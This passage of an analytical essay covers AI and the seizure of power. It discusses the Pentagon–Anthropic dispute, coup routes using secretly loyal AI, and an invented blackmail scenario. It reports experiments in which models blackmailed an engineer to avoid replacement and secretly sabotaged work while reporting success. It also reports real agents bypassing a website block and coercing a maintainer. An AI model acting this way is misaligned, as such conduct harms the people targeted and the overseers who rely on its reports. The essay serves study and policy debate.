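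In the meantime, the Department can keep removing Claude and stop contractors from using it in their work for the Department. Other federal agencies can still use Claude under this ruling. In September the Department was already close to moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). But Steptoe noted in October that the Department had still not posted the formal order needed to apply the exclusion broadly.

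### Private companies as a check on the state

A company that refuses to let a government use its model for surveillance is like an officer who refuses to make an arrest. Either refusal matters most when nobody else will do the job. As long as several AI companies offer models good enough for the work, a government can replace any one of them, just as Montesinos could replace the politicians he bribed, but not the television channels. The Pentagon had a replacement for Anthropic on the day of the deadline.

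Anthropic's refusal may still have had some effect. Replacing Claude took months, and the CIA, which used it, reportedly pressed both sides to settle. The public also learned from the dispute what the Pentagon reportedly wanted to do with purchased data. OpenAI added its wording about such data only after this publicity, so Anthropic may have influenced a competitor's contract more than its own. But it could have this influence only because Amodei was willing to argue in public, and the government's measures and the D.C. Circuit's ruling make that riskier for the next company.

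In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the exclusion while the case continued. It weighed military needs in wartime against "relatively contained" financial harm to one company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. That comparison leaves out the people whose data the government might analyse, who had no part in the contract. Neither court had to decide whether the government may use AI on records it has bought about them.

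A supplier would also have difficulty enforcing such a restriction. Anthropic could not see how the Department used Claude, which helped persuade Lin that the company could not sabotage operations. For the same reason, Anthropic could not have discovered someone using Claude to search Americans' location data. OpenAI could learn more if it runs its models in its own cloud and monitors them, but then a private company would be watching classified work, and the Pentagon might well object to that too.

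Companies can also change their policies. OpenAI banned all military use of its models when Shoker joined in 2021 but had softened the ban by 2024, and Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions during the negotiations. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported Anthropic in court but objected that people's privacy should not depend on contract talks between a company and the government. These positions are compatible because a company should be free to refuse without punishment, even if its refusal is a poor substitute for a law. A ban passed by Congress would apply no matter which company's model the Pentagon used, and would remain in force if that company's chief executive changed his mind.

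## How a company leader or head of state could seize power with AI

The Pentagon found a replacement for Anthropic within hours, but no ruler can yet replace an army that refuses to obey. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that if AI made this possible, a very small group, or even one person, could seize control of a country, including an established democracy. Heads of state, military officials and leaders of AI companies would be best placed to try.

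Davidson and colleagues' argument depends on AI far more capable than today's. It would have to surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking, and control robots that can do a soldier's job. They note that many researchers and industry leaders think this could plausibly happen within five or ten years. They also cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median forecasts for human-level AI ranged from 2047 to 2116, depending on the definition.

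### Why rulers have needed other people

A ruler needs soldiers to use force, officials to carry out policies and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them can refuse. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson describes a military coup in Ghana. So many parts of society were unhappy with the new government that the soldiers eventually handed power back to a more democratic one.

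Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a coup mainly want to avoid fighting each other, so they join whichever side they think will win. People who stage a coup therefore capture radio stations and announce that they have already succeeded. If nobody contradicts them, the announcement can come true, and a few battalions have sometimes been enough to take power this way. An automated army might be even easier to take over. Davidson thinks a coup could succeed if 10% of the army's weapons obeyed the plotters and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

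AI could also weaken a government's economic reasons for treating citizens well. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a country would no longer need empowered and healthy citizens to stay competitive. Governments funded by oil instead of taxes on their citizens often become less accountable to them, and a government funded by taxes on AI companies might too.

Davidson and colleagues estimate how many AI workers one company could run in 2030 by dividing its computing power by the computing power of a human brain:

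10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 1 million, and 10²³ ÷ 10¹³ = 10 billion

Both quantities are in calculations per second. The range is enormous because nobody knows how much computation a brain does, and the estimate assumes that AI will use computing power as efficiently as a brain. Even a million copies running around the clock would work as many hours as about four million full-time employees. They could replace analysts and clerks, but replacing soldiers would also require a very large number of robots.

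### Obedient AI, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

Davidson and colleagues identify three things that would make a coup easier. One is an AI workforce with *singular loyalty*, meaning it openly obeys a particular leader instead of the law or the institution. A president could argue that military AI should simply be under the commander-in-chief's control, as weapons always have been. Davidson believes this would violate the spirit of the US Constitution, but he isn't confident that the text forbids it.

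An AI model may become loyal to a leader without anyone asking it to. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight leading models in 5,757 trials. The models had to advise a fictional company on whether to make investments that cost money at first and paid off later. The results suggest that they adjusted their advice to serve the personal interests of the chief executive they reported to, although nobody had told them to. Giving biased investment advice is very different from helping with a coup, but a government that installs an AI model in a ministry can't assume that the model will put the ministry's interests ahead of the minister's.

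A *secret loyalty* is a hidden disposition, built into an AI model, to serve a particular person or group. A chief executive who had replaced human researchers with obedient AI could tell it to build such a loyalty into the next generation of models. Each generation would build the same loyalty into the next, and eventually an army would buy weapons designed by one of these models.

Early versions of secret loyalties already exist. According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, researchers can train them into freely downloadable models, and auditors who can only question the models from outside fail to find the loyalties. The paper also mentions a widely used model that regularly looked up one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) found that some AI systems play down their creators'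 controversies. These examples are much simpler than a loyalty that survives several generations of models and expert attempts to find it.

Auditors have some advantages in detecting an AI that is secretly loyal to one person. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that only a few people are plausible beneficiaries, so auditors know whose interests to look for. Different companies' models are also unlikely to be loyal to the same person, so auditors can use one company's model to check another's. But an attacker inside the company may know which tests the auditors use and can train the model to pass them.

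The last danger is *exclusive access*, in which a few people have much more powerful AI than everyone else. Davidson and colleagues expect rising costs to reduce the number of leading developers, and governments may merge the remaining ones for security reasons. Within a company, executives could demand models without safety restrictions, and employees could lose access to the company's models as AI takes over their work.

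That last change has begun. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the safety organisation Apollo Research, collects figures that the companies have published. In August 2026 about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at Anthropic at any one time. OpenAI's research organisation used 5.7 days of agents' work for each day of human work. People still set the overall direction and decided whether to release a model, but they checked very little of what the agents did. Anthropic's monitoring software flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, and staff read about 50, or at most roughly one in a million of all transcripts. Pistillo and colleagues mainly fear that an AI system with goals of its own could exploit this lack of checking. A chief executive who wanted to hide something from the staff could do the same.

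### Routes to power

Davidson and colleagues describe four ways to stage a coup with military AI:

| Route | How the plotter gains armed force | What has to be in place |
|---|---|---|
| Command structure | Autonomous weapons obey one leader, even when the orders are illegal | The army has deployed weapons that put this leader's orders first |
| Secret loyalty | Weapons obey someone outside the chain of command | The army has bought weapons designed with compromised AI |
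| Hacking | The plotter disables some weapons and takes over others | Autonomous weapons are widespread, and the plotter is far better at hacking than the army is at defence |
| Secret build-up | AI designs new weapons and robots manufacture them | The plotter has automated factories and a large technological lead |

A plotter could also use AI to help with an ordinary coup. There were over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. A more gradual method is the executive coup, in which an elected leader removes the checks on their power one by one. Davidson's main example is Venezuela, which had been a democracy for decades but by 2020 was widely considered authoritarian.

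AI would help such a leader enforce laws selectively. Governments often have legal powers they rarely use because they lack the staff. With enough AI workers, they could investigate every opponent's taxes. Leaders could also replace officials who might object, such as members of an electoral commission.

A coup by a president seems more plausible than one by a company's leader. A company's leader would have to hide the AI's loyalty to them, perhaps for years, while a president could take most steps openly and claim a legal reason for each. Presidents also already command police and an army.

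### An illustration with a user archive

The following scenario is an invented illustration, not a forecast. The president of a democracy is nearing the end of her last permitted term and wants to stay in office. After a terrorist attack, parliament gives her office a permanent connection to the archive of the country's most popular chatbot. She also has a capable AI model without safety restrictions, but her soldiers are still human.

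She starts with the constitutional court, because its nine judges will decide whether she can postpone the election. Three already support her, so she needs two of the other six. Suppose that each of the six has a 30% chance of having told the chatbot something ruinous, and that half of those she threatens will give in. If she threatens everyone she can, her chance of getting at least two votes is

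1 − 0.85⁶ − 6 × 0.15 × 0.85⁵ ≈ 22%

Without the archive, her model could search only public records. If these contained something ruinous about just 5% of judges, her chance would be less than 1%. The archive therefore helps her a great deal, but there is still a 62% chance that at least one of the judges she threatens will refuse, and that judge could then expose her. Montesinos reduced this risk by paying most of the people he needed, and she might have to do the same.

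Next she looks for people who could organise opposition, such as union leaders, mayors and army officers. A model could guess many of their views from public statements. She can learn what they kept private from the archive. A colonel, for instance, recently asked the chatbot when an officer may refuse an order, though he may only have been preparing a lecture. Opponents who don't use this chatbot aren't in the archive, and a chatbot's records reveal less about who works with whom than a store of emails would. If she dismisses the colonel, she needs a replacement who will obey her.

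The archive can then help her choose when to approach people. Experiments have found that personal information does little to make an argument more persuasive, but they didn't test whether knowing when someone is wavering helps. A member of parliament who asks the chatbot one evening how she would pay her mortgage if she lost her seat may be open to an offer the next morning. On the day of the coup, control of the model might matter more than the archive. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, officers hack an AI adviser that most of the military uses and have it tell everyone that the coup already has broad support. This could fail if commanders phone each other and say what they really think.

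Finally, she watches for resistance. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes how a government can use predictive policing to control opponents before they act. If strike organisers use the chatbot to draft leaflets, the president could learn of the strike days before it begins. She would still need police to arrest the organisers, and others would probably stop using the chatbot once the arrests started.

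By now she may have a favourable ruling from the court and a list of likely opponents, but she still can't clear a large crowd from the square outside parliament. The Stasi's files on its opponents were little help against the crowds of 1989. If the police and army refuse to act, the archive can't replace them. If she had robots that obeyed her, she could clear the square without knowing any of the protesters' secrets. So the archive is most useful to a ruler who still depends on people and has to pressure them into helping.

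She also needs legitimacy, the widespread belief that she has a right to govern. Davidson expects a president with a loyal robot army to use as little force as possible, because she would still benefit from people accepting her leadership. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues point out that the power of AI is fragile because it lacks the social acceptance that states and companies have. She would therefore probably keep the courts and parliament and have them approve what she had already decided. She could get their formal approval through blackmail, but it would give her much less legitimacy if the public found out.

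### Rivals, leaks and reluctant helpers

If several companies and countries have similar AI, one person's AI gives them no decisive advantage. This is a good reason to doubt that a company leader could stage a coup. Davidson thinks even two separate developers would greatly reduce the danger, because each could inspect the other's models, and an army could use one company's AI to run a robot and the other's to switch it off. It is a weaker reason to doubt that a head of state could seize power, since opponents with excellent AI still couldn't install it in the government's weapons. Wide access to AI also has dangers. Sienicki and Sienicki ask whether anyone could monitor and govern powerful capabilities once they had spread.

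A leading company might also pull far ahead. Once AI does most AI research, whoever has the best models could improve them fastest. Pistillo and colleagues quote the companies' expectation that an early advantage could turn "into a durable lead in AI itself," but the companies benefit when investors believe this forecast. The leader would also need enough chips, and governments would have strong reasons to intervene.

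Leaks would be a serious problem for a company's leader, since employees talk and often move to competitors. Someone could also discover the plot years later by running a better test on a stored copy of the model. Davidson and colleagues reply that a leader could first replace the employees who might notice. Until then, the leader needs people who can refuse or call a journalist, so the early stages of such a plot are the easiest to stop.

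The AI might not be reliable. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, argued that a chief executive who can build an AI with one hidden loyalty should worry that it has another. Even a one in twenty chance that the AI would seize power for itself might deter someone who already has a comfortable life. Davidson answered that companies may release their models despite such doubts, and that training a model to serve its owner doesn't obviously make it less loyal. He conceded that a plotter would probably have to spread the AI through the military faster than rivals spread theirs, so a leader who took the danger seriously would have reason to hesitate.

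Davidson thinks it might be impossible to control an entire future army through one company's models. The army would probably use hundreds of different AI systems in many kinds of equipment, and its own engineers would inspect the designs for signs of foreign interference.

Courts are a less certain obstacle. Davidson and colleagues had hoped that contracts would restrain governments, because a government can't change a supplier's terms on its own. In the dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon could not change the terms, but it punished the company and turned to competitors. A judge temporarily blocked part of the punishment about four weeks after Hegseth's announcement, which would be too late to stop a coup that took a week. If democracy erodes gradually, courts have more time to act, but the leader also has time to appoint friendly judges.

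Other critics expect institutions to adopt AI slowly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that people and organisations need time to change how they work, particularly where mistakes are dangerous. They expect this change to take decades. If they are right, human soldiers and officials will still be able to refuse orders for a long time, and the public will have time to make rules.

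Davidson and colleagues accept that obedient or secretly loyal AI becomes dangerous only after governments and armies use it widely. They expect an arms race or a war to speed up adoption despite the military's usual caution. Their hacking route also requires autonomous weapons to be widespread, but the secret build-up does not. Slow adoption would make most of their routes less likely in the near future, but it would not rule them all out. AI companies are automating their own work much faster than armies are, so exclusive access may become a problem long before robot soldiers do.

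### Davidson's 10% estimate

Davidson estimated the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10% in his interview with Filan, but called the number "very made up". A summary of another interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, gives the same figure for the next 30 years.

Davidson thinks some of the conditions will probably be met. He expects very few companies to develop the most powerful AI, and he expects their leaders to want somewhat more influence. He is less sure that anyone would do something as extreme as building in a secret loyalty, or that it would work. He suggested a probability of about 40% for each of these two steps:

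0.4 × 0.4 = 16%

This figure is higher than 10%, but it leaves out the conditions Davidson considers likely. Including two such conditions, each with a probability of 80%, would lower it to about 10%. He then wondered whether his estimate should be higher, because a coup could come from either a company or the government.

None of these probabilities is based on data from similar events, because there have been none. Coups in rich democracies are very rare, and past coups all relied on human helpers, so history is a poor guide to coups that don't need them. Davidson's estimate mostly shows that he takes the danger about as seriously as a takeover by AI itself, which he also puts at roughly 10%. He thinks the risk of an executive coup is larger in fairly autocratic countries, such as China and Russia, because their leaders have already removed most of the obstacles.

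### What would make such rule hard to reverse

Dictatorships often end when supporters desert, workers strike or the dictator dies. AI could make each of these less of a threat. A ruler with an automated army and economy could ignore a strike and eventually replace even the allies who helped with the coup. Davidson and colleagues add that AI systems could keep pursuing the ruler's goals indefinitely. The ruler's death might then not lead to a new government.

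An archive of users' personal data, and machines to act on it, could help a company leader or head of state isolate critics before they found each other. The Stasi failed to do this in 1989. It would work less well if people learned to organise in person, as they did before phones.

Even a fully automated dictatorship in one country might not last. Davidson and colleagues note that other states could intervene, unless they had agreed not to. The country might also have to import chips or spare parts, which would give foreign suppliers leverage over its ruler. A coup in the country with the most advanced AI would be harder to undo, because the new ruler might be able to dominate other countries.

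Some protections against coups could also make bad governments last longer. Davidson and colleagues want AI systems to obey the law rather than a leader, but Filan pointed out that the United States exists because colonists broke British law. An automated army that always enforced the law might have stopped them. Davidson agreed that even a careful version of this rule could make too much permanent. He said that automating an army decides which side it will take in a constitutional crisis, even if nobody has considered the question.

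A ruler with no human supporters would also depend completely on AI. If the AI systems only appeared loyal, they could take power from the ruler, who would have no soldiers or officials to help resist them.

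## AI agents with access to private correspondence

An AI system could use private messages against people without any human telling it to. In a 2025 test, Anthropic gave AI models access to a fictional company's email, and some of them tried to blackmail an employee. In 2026 AI agents got into real computer systems without permission, though none of these break-ins is known to have involved blackmail or an attempt to gain power. People could also lose control more slowly, by leaving more and more decisions to AI systems that never attack anyone.

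An agent that manages someone's email starts with two of the five steps complete. The email service has already collected the messages, and the agent has to read them to do its job. The agent can also send messages, so it could make a threat without anyone's help.

### The blackmail experiments

Researchers gave Claude Opus 4 emails implying that it would soon be replaced with a new AI system, and that the engineer in charge of the replacement was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the engineer went ahead. Anthropic first described the test in the system card for its Claude 4 models, a report on how they behaved in tests. *Agentic Misalignment*, a blog post by Simon Willison, quotes the passage.

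In June 2025 Anthropic published a larger study of 16 models from several companies and called the behaviour *agentic misalignment*, meaning that an AI agent pursues a goal of its own against the instructions of the people it works for. Some scenarios gave the models an opportunity for corporate espionage or murder. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that Claude Opus 4 made threats in up to 96% of runs of the blackmail scenario. Fortune (2025) reported that the researchers thought similar behaviour in different companies' models pointed to a fundamental risk rather than one company's mistake.

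The threat against the engineer is the simplest form of leverage. Like Montesinos's brothel tapes, the secret compromised only the person being threatened. The engineer could normally punish a model by shutting it down, but in this scenario he was already about to do that.

The researchers wrote that they had deliberately forced the models to choose between failure and harm. They expected a model in a real company to have better options, such as raising its concerns with someone. The 96% figure therefore doesn't indicate how often AI agents in real workplaces will blackmail people. The experiment does show that a model could pick out a compromising fact, connect it to the person who was about to replace it, and write a usable threat without being asked.

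Even rare blackmail could matter if agents read enough email. Suppose that they manage a million inboxes, that one inbox in 10,000 presents such a temptation each year, and that the agent gives in 1% of the time:

1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.01 = 1 case a year

These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones.

### Training models not to blackmail

Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has resorted to blackmail in this test. Its researchers had considered two explanations for the earlier threats: either post-training had accidentally rewarded such behaviour, or it had failed to remove behaviour the models learned from their original training text. They now favour the second explanation, because nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tool use.

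In a post on X quoted in heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, Anthropic blamed the blackmail on internet text that portrays AI as evil and self-preserving. When Anthropic trained a smaller model on documents about the principles it wants Claude to follow, together with stories about AIs that behave well, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. This suggests that stories may influence how a model acts, but the result doesn't separate their effect from that of the other documents.

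Training on examples of an AI resisting temptation in situations very similar to the test reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the researchers rewrote the examples so that the AI also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to 3%. They achieved the same improvement with far fewer examples in which a user faces a dilemma and the AI gives advice. This result is more encouraging because those examples looked nothing like the test, so the training probably changed the model's behaviour more generally.

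However, the perfect scores are weak evidence of how models behave outside tests, because a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test would also get one. Haiku 4.5, the first model to get a perfect score, often remarked during the tests that it seemed to be in one. Anthropic therefore left the full results out of its system card and wrote, in a passage Willison quotes, that it did not trust them to represent behaviour in real extreme situations. Anthropic does not think today's models are capable enough for a tendency to blackmail to be catastrophic, but it concedes that its audits can't rule out Claude choosing to take catastrophic action on its own.

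### Sabotage and leaks in newer models

*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) tested models from six companies in new simulated jobs because the old scenarios had become familiar.

In one simulation, an agent was running an AI company's experiment to remove a model's internal representations of introspection, and had already objected to it. In that role, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly made the procedure ineffective, reported that the run had succeeded, and admitted what it had done only when the project leader asked directly. It interfered in 19 of 20 runs and hid the interference in 11. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, hid its interference once. The other ten models never hid any interference, but many interfered openly. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, did so in 13 of 20 runs.

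In another simulation, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 worked on the laptop of a fictional founder who was closing his company and hiding from its investors that he had paid himself $35,000. In one run, it helped him by removing the payment from a company record. In another, it found stronger evidence, passed facts from his files to the lawyer handling the closure, and warned the investors even though he had told it to stop.

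The agent had decided for itself whose secrets to reveal, though many people would approve of the warning. An agent that disobeys its owner to expose fraud could also misread the accounts and expose someone innocent. It might be right more often than a human employee, but its owner would still have less control over a private archive than he thought.

Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking models by these results. They searched for scenarios that would produce failures, and adapted some of them to particular models. They also ran each scenario only 20 times per model. Even when a model never misbehaved, their statistical method gives an upper limit for its true rate of

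3.84 ÷ (20 + 3.84) ≈ 16%

where 3.84 is a constant for 95% confidence. Gemini also remarked in 12 of its 20 sabotage runs that the situation might be a test. It sabotaged the experiment secretly in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, so there is little sign that suspecting a test made the difference.

### Real break-ins in 2026

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent entered a restricted part of a government website with statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI was training its models to answer questions about Australian health data and government spending. BOL News' *OpenAI AI agent gains unauthorized access to Australian health portal* reports that the site blocked the agent's request for information, and that the agent then got around the restriction and reached non-public files. The Ukrainian news site bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*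 reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained that the agent did not take no for an answer.

The portal held aggregate statistics rather than patients' records. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026) reports that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached records about individuals. The files would therefore have been useless for blackmail. The agent also had no apparent use for leverage over anyone, since it was only looking for answers to questions about public spending. The incident is less sinister than the experiments but in one respect more worrying, because the agent ignored a restriction even though it faced no threat of replacement.

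OpenAI learned of the break-in in August and notified the Australian government through a general inbox on 10 September, 84 days after the intrusion. Albanese was unhappy about the delay and said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI said its models had taken "actions we did not intend". The agent also used three other government websites, but officials said it had permission to access the information there.

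The Medicare case was one of several. According to bzh.life, Google's Gemini entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May 2026. None of these agents is known to have blackmailed anyone or tried to gain power.

In one real case, with no known break-in, an AI agent tried to coerce someone. Lynch and colleagues describe how a maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts, rejected code that the agent had submitted. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. The dispute was trivial, but the agent could have done more harm if it had also had access to his private messages.

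### Control over one agent and control over society

Failing to stop one agent does not mean a company has lost control of AI in general. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People therefore need to be able to choose and change their goals. They also need to notice what is happening, decide how to respond and intervene, with enough capacity to deal with obstacles. The parts of their organisation must also work towards compatible goals.

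The Medicare case was mainly a failure of detection. The Australian government did not detect the break-in, and OpenAI did not detect it until August. Both could still act once they knew. Chiodo, a researcher at Cambridge, told reporters that the case might be a significant escalation from other recent incidents, but it was still a long way from a situation in which society can't correct its AI systems.

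The definition also implies that people can lose control without an AI system gaining it. If several companies' agents flood a hospital with automated requests and staff can no longer find messages from patients, the hospital has lost some of its ability to achieve its goals, although no AI runs it.

### Handing over decisions step by step

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that humanity could permanently lose its influence over society through many small changes of this kind, even if AI capabilities never leap suddenly and no AI system seizes power.

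Their argument begins with why institutions serve people. Some of the reasons are explicit controls, such as elections, laws and consumers' choices. Others are implicit. A company needs workers and a state needs officials, soldiers and taxpayers, so neither can neglect people completely. If AI does the work instead, institutions lose this reason to serve them. The explicit controls may then weaken too, because people have less money and bargaining power to defend them.

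Suppose that a ministry receives more letters from citizens than its staff can read:

1. An agent sorts and summarises the letters, and officials decide how to answer.
2. The agent's draft answers are almost always good, so officials approve them without reading the letters.
3. The ministry stops replacing officials who retire, and those who remain no longer know enough to disagree with the agent.
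4. Citizens use their own agents to write to the ministry, and the number of letters grows until only AI can read them.

Each step saves money or time, and a ministry that refused would fall behind the others. The minister can still overrule the agent but knows little beyond its summaries. The same thing can happen inside AI companies, where people already check very little of what their agents do.

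Changes in one part of society can also speed up changes in another. Companies that need few workers could use their profits to lobby for rules that suit them. If AI also produced most of what people read and watched, it could influence how they thought about those rules. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could run the state efficiently while citizens have little say in it.

Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone planning it, unlike a coup, whose plotters the police can arrest, or a secret loyalty, which someone has to build into an AI. There may be nobody to stop and no obvious moment to resist. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think prevention would take international coordination and extensive regulation, because one company or country that kept people in charge could lose to competitors that did not.

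### Early signs in chatbot conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for milder forms of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Claude. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic at the time and used software to rate the conversations, so the study is also an example of a company using AI to read its own archive.

The researchers considered a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs were inaccurate, their value judgments were not really their own, or their actions didn't fit their values. They mostly measured the potential for disempowerment, since they couldn't see what people did after the conversations. The most common severe problem was a risk of distorted beliefs, which they found in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

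Some users let Claude write their private correspondence. They asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, sometimes asked how many hours to wait before replying, and appeared to send the messages as written. A few later regretted this, and one wrote that "it wasn't me".

Among conversations that users sent feedback on, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The reason is unclear, partly because the kinds of users who send feedback may have changed. Users also gave the moderate and severe cases a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that trains its models to please users might make the problem worse without meaning to.

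The study is only indirect evidence for Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because people who let a chatbot write their love letters do not thereby lose their jobs or the right to vote. Sharma and colleagues suggest a connection that their data don't test, which is that teams of people and AI may outcompete people working alone even if the teams' work no longer reflects what the people value.

### Whether people would resist

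One objection is that gradual disempowerment would leave some people in charge. If companies' AI systems do what the owners want, the profits go to shareholders, who can decide how to spend them. Most people might lose their influence, but the result would be an oligarchy rather than rule by nobody. This objection is strong as long as owners understand what their companies are doing, but weaker if they depend on AI for that understanding, because a company could then go on growing while its owners had little idea what it was for.

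People could also ask their own AI assistants where this was leading and what to do about it. A reliable assistant would tell them, and might help them organise. But they would have to ask and accept unwelcome answers. The high ratings for flattering chatbots in Sharma and colleagues' study give some reason to doubt they would, though liking flattery is different from ignoring a warning about one's livelihood.

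Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues treat technology as if it developed by itself. Their scenario includes feedback that speeds up disempowerment but none that slows it, such as protest movements or political conflict. Jedlička thinks it implausible that a society would slide into catastrophe without serious opposition. He expects the prospect of advanced AI to cause major upheavals, possibly before the technology arrives.

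A simple calculation shows how much opposition could matter. Sienicki and Sienicki describe human influence on a scale from 0 (no meaningful influence) to 1 (strong influence). Call it h, and suppose that it starts at 1 and that people give up 10% of what remains each year. After 20 years, h is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, and it keeps falling towards zero. Now suppose that people also win back 5% of what they have lost each year:

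h next year = h − 0.10h + 0.05(1 − h)

Their influence then settles at one third instead of falling to zero. They have lost a great deal but can still recover more by trying harder. In this calculation, disempowerment would be permanent only if the 5% had fallen to zero and could not rise again.

Kulveit and colleagues have reason to expect people's leverage to fall, because workers could no longer win concessions by striking if AI could do their jobs. Jedlička's criticism makes an unopposed decline in human influence less plausible, but he doesn't show that the opposition would win. Resistance would have the best chance while institutions still need people, which may be before most people see any reason to resist.

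## Ways to stop archive holders from reading or using what they hold

Each of the five steps from holding an archive to ruling has at least one protection that could block it. Blocking an early step is usually safer, because nobody can bribe, hack or order a company into revealing messages it can't read. The protections differ in who has to comply with them and who could detect a violation.

| Step | Protection | Who must comply | Who can check | Legal status in late 2026 |
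|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | Short retention | Companies | Regulators, auditors | EU law limits storage but sets no fixed period; the US has no general limit |
| Collect | Warrants for purchased data | Government agencies | Judges, legislators | Not US federal law; Montana has a state law |
| Read | Private AI computation | Companies and their suppliers | Users' devices, outside researchers | Voluntary |
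| Read | Privilege for AI conversations | Police, prosecutors, opponents in lawsuits | Judges | Proposal |
| Act | Duty of loyalty to users | Companies | Courts, regulators | Proposal in the US |
| Act | Bans on manipulation and social scoring | Companies and public bodies | National regulators | In force in the EU since February 2025 |
| Act | Collective bargaining over data | Companies that sign an agreement | Users' representatives | Possible by contract, but may conflict with antitrust law |
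| Do without helpers | Audits for secret loyalties | AI developers | Auditors with inside access | No specific legal duty |
| Do without helpers | Several AI providers | Governments and armies | Legislators | Policy choice |
| Block correction | Notices and transparency reports | Companies | Users, journalists | Mostly voluntary in the US |

### Deleting more and buying less

*When your AI knows you better than anyone*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy website, suggests that conversations could be deleted automatically after three months. For someone who has used a chatbot steadily for five years, this would remove 57 of 60 months of conversations, or 95% of the archive, including most of the old confessions a blackmailer could use. It would do less to stop archive holders from inferring personal traits, because Zaman and Garimella found that a small part of a chat history can hold most of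 the clues to someone's country and gender. The company would also have to delete the chatbot's memory of the user, or a summary of the deleted conversations would survive.

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has deleted data, and a court can order it to stop deleting, as happened to OpenAI. EU law bars companies from keeping personal data longer than necessary, but the company first decides what is necessary.

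A warrant rule for purchased data would stop government agencies from buying records they would otherwise need a judge's permission to demand. A federal bill to create such a rule stalled in the Senate, but Montana adopted one for its state and local authorities in 2025. The rule would not stop a foreign government or a private blackmailer from buying the same records. An agency might also pay a contractor to analyse the data and report only the conclusions, unless the law covered that too.

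### Running a model on data the provider can't read

With end-to-end encryption, only the people in a conversation have the keys to read it. This works for messages between people, but a language model needs the unencrypted text to summarise a message. The simplest solution is to run the model on the user's own phone, but phones can't run the largest models. Hazy Research's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2025) notes that other privacy techniques either make the answers worse or are several orders of magnitude slower.

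*Private AI computation* instead runs the model on a server designed to stop its owner from seeing inside. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for AI features on its devices. Meta's Private Processing does tasks such as summarising WhatsApp messages, and Google has a similar system called Private AI Compute. Confer, a chatbot from Signal creator Moxie Marlinspike, also takes this approach. Speed is no longer a serious obstacle, since Hazy Research measured a delay of just under 1% with a fairly large model and long inputs.

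Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes what happens when a user asks for a summary of her unread messages. Her phone obtains a credential that proves she is a genuine user without identifying her. It encrypts the messages with a temporary key that only the phone and the sealed server have, then adds another layer of encryption for transit. The phone first reaches the server through a relay run by another company, Fastly, which removes her internet address. Fastly can see who is asking but not what she is asking for, and Meta's ordinary systems can see neither. For some features, the phone then contacts the chosen server directly, so Meta may see her address.

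Hiding the user's identity makes it harder to attack one particular person. With Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the phone also encrypts each request for only a few of the servers, and the system that proposes those servers doesn't receive the user's identity. If there were 1,000 servers and the phone encrypted each request for 10 of them, an attacker who broke into one server could decrypt at most about 1% of requests and could not choose whose. The text of a request might still reveal who wrote it.

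The server decrypts the request in a *trusted execution environment*, an area that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine and from its administrators. Meta uses AMD processors, which encrypt the area's memory with keys that the rest of the machine can't access, and NVIDIA graphics chips with similar protections. Google uses a hardened version of its own AI chips. These designs prevent engineers from logging in to inspect a faulty server, as they normally could. Apple's servers also have no general logging system, and only types of records that Apple has specified in advance can leave the machine.

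### How a phone checks the server

The user can't inspect Meta's data centre, so her phone requires proof of what the server is running before it sends anything. Cohere, an AI company, explains this proof, called *attestation*, as showing whether the hardware is genuine, configured securely and running the expected code.

When the server starts, its security chip calculates a fingerprint h of the software. If anyone changes even one character of the software, the fingerprint changes. The phone sends the server a random number r. The chip then signs a report containing the fingerprint and r, using a key based on a secret that the manufacturer built into it. The phone sends the messages only if

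the signature is valid, r′ = r, and h ∈ L

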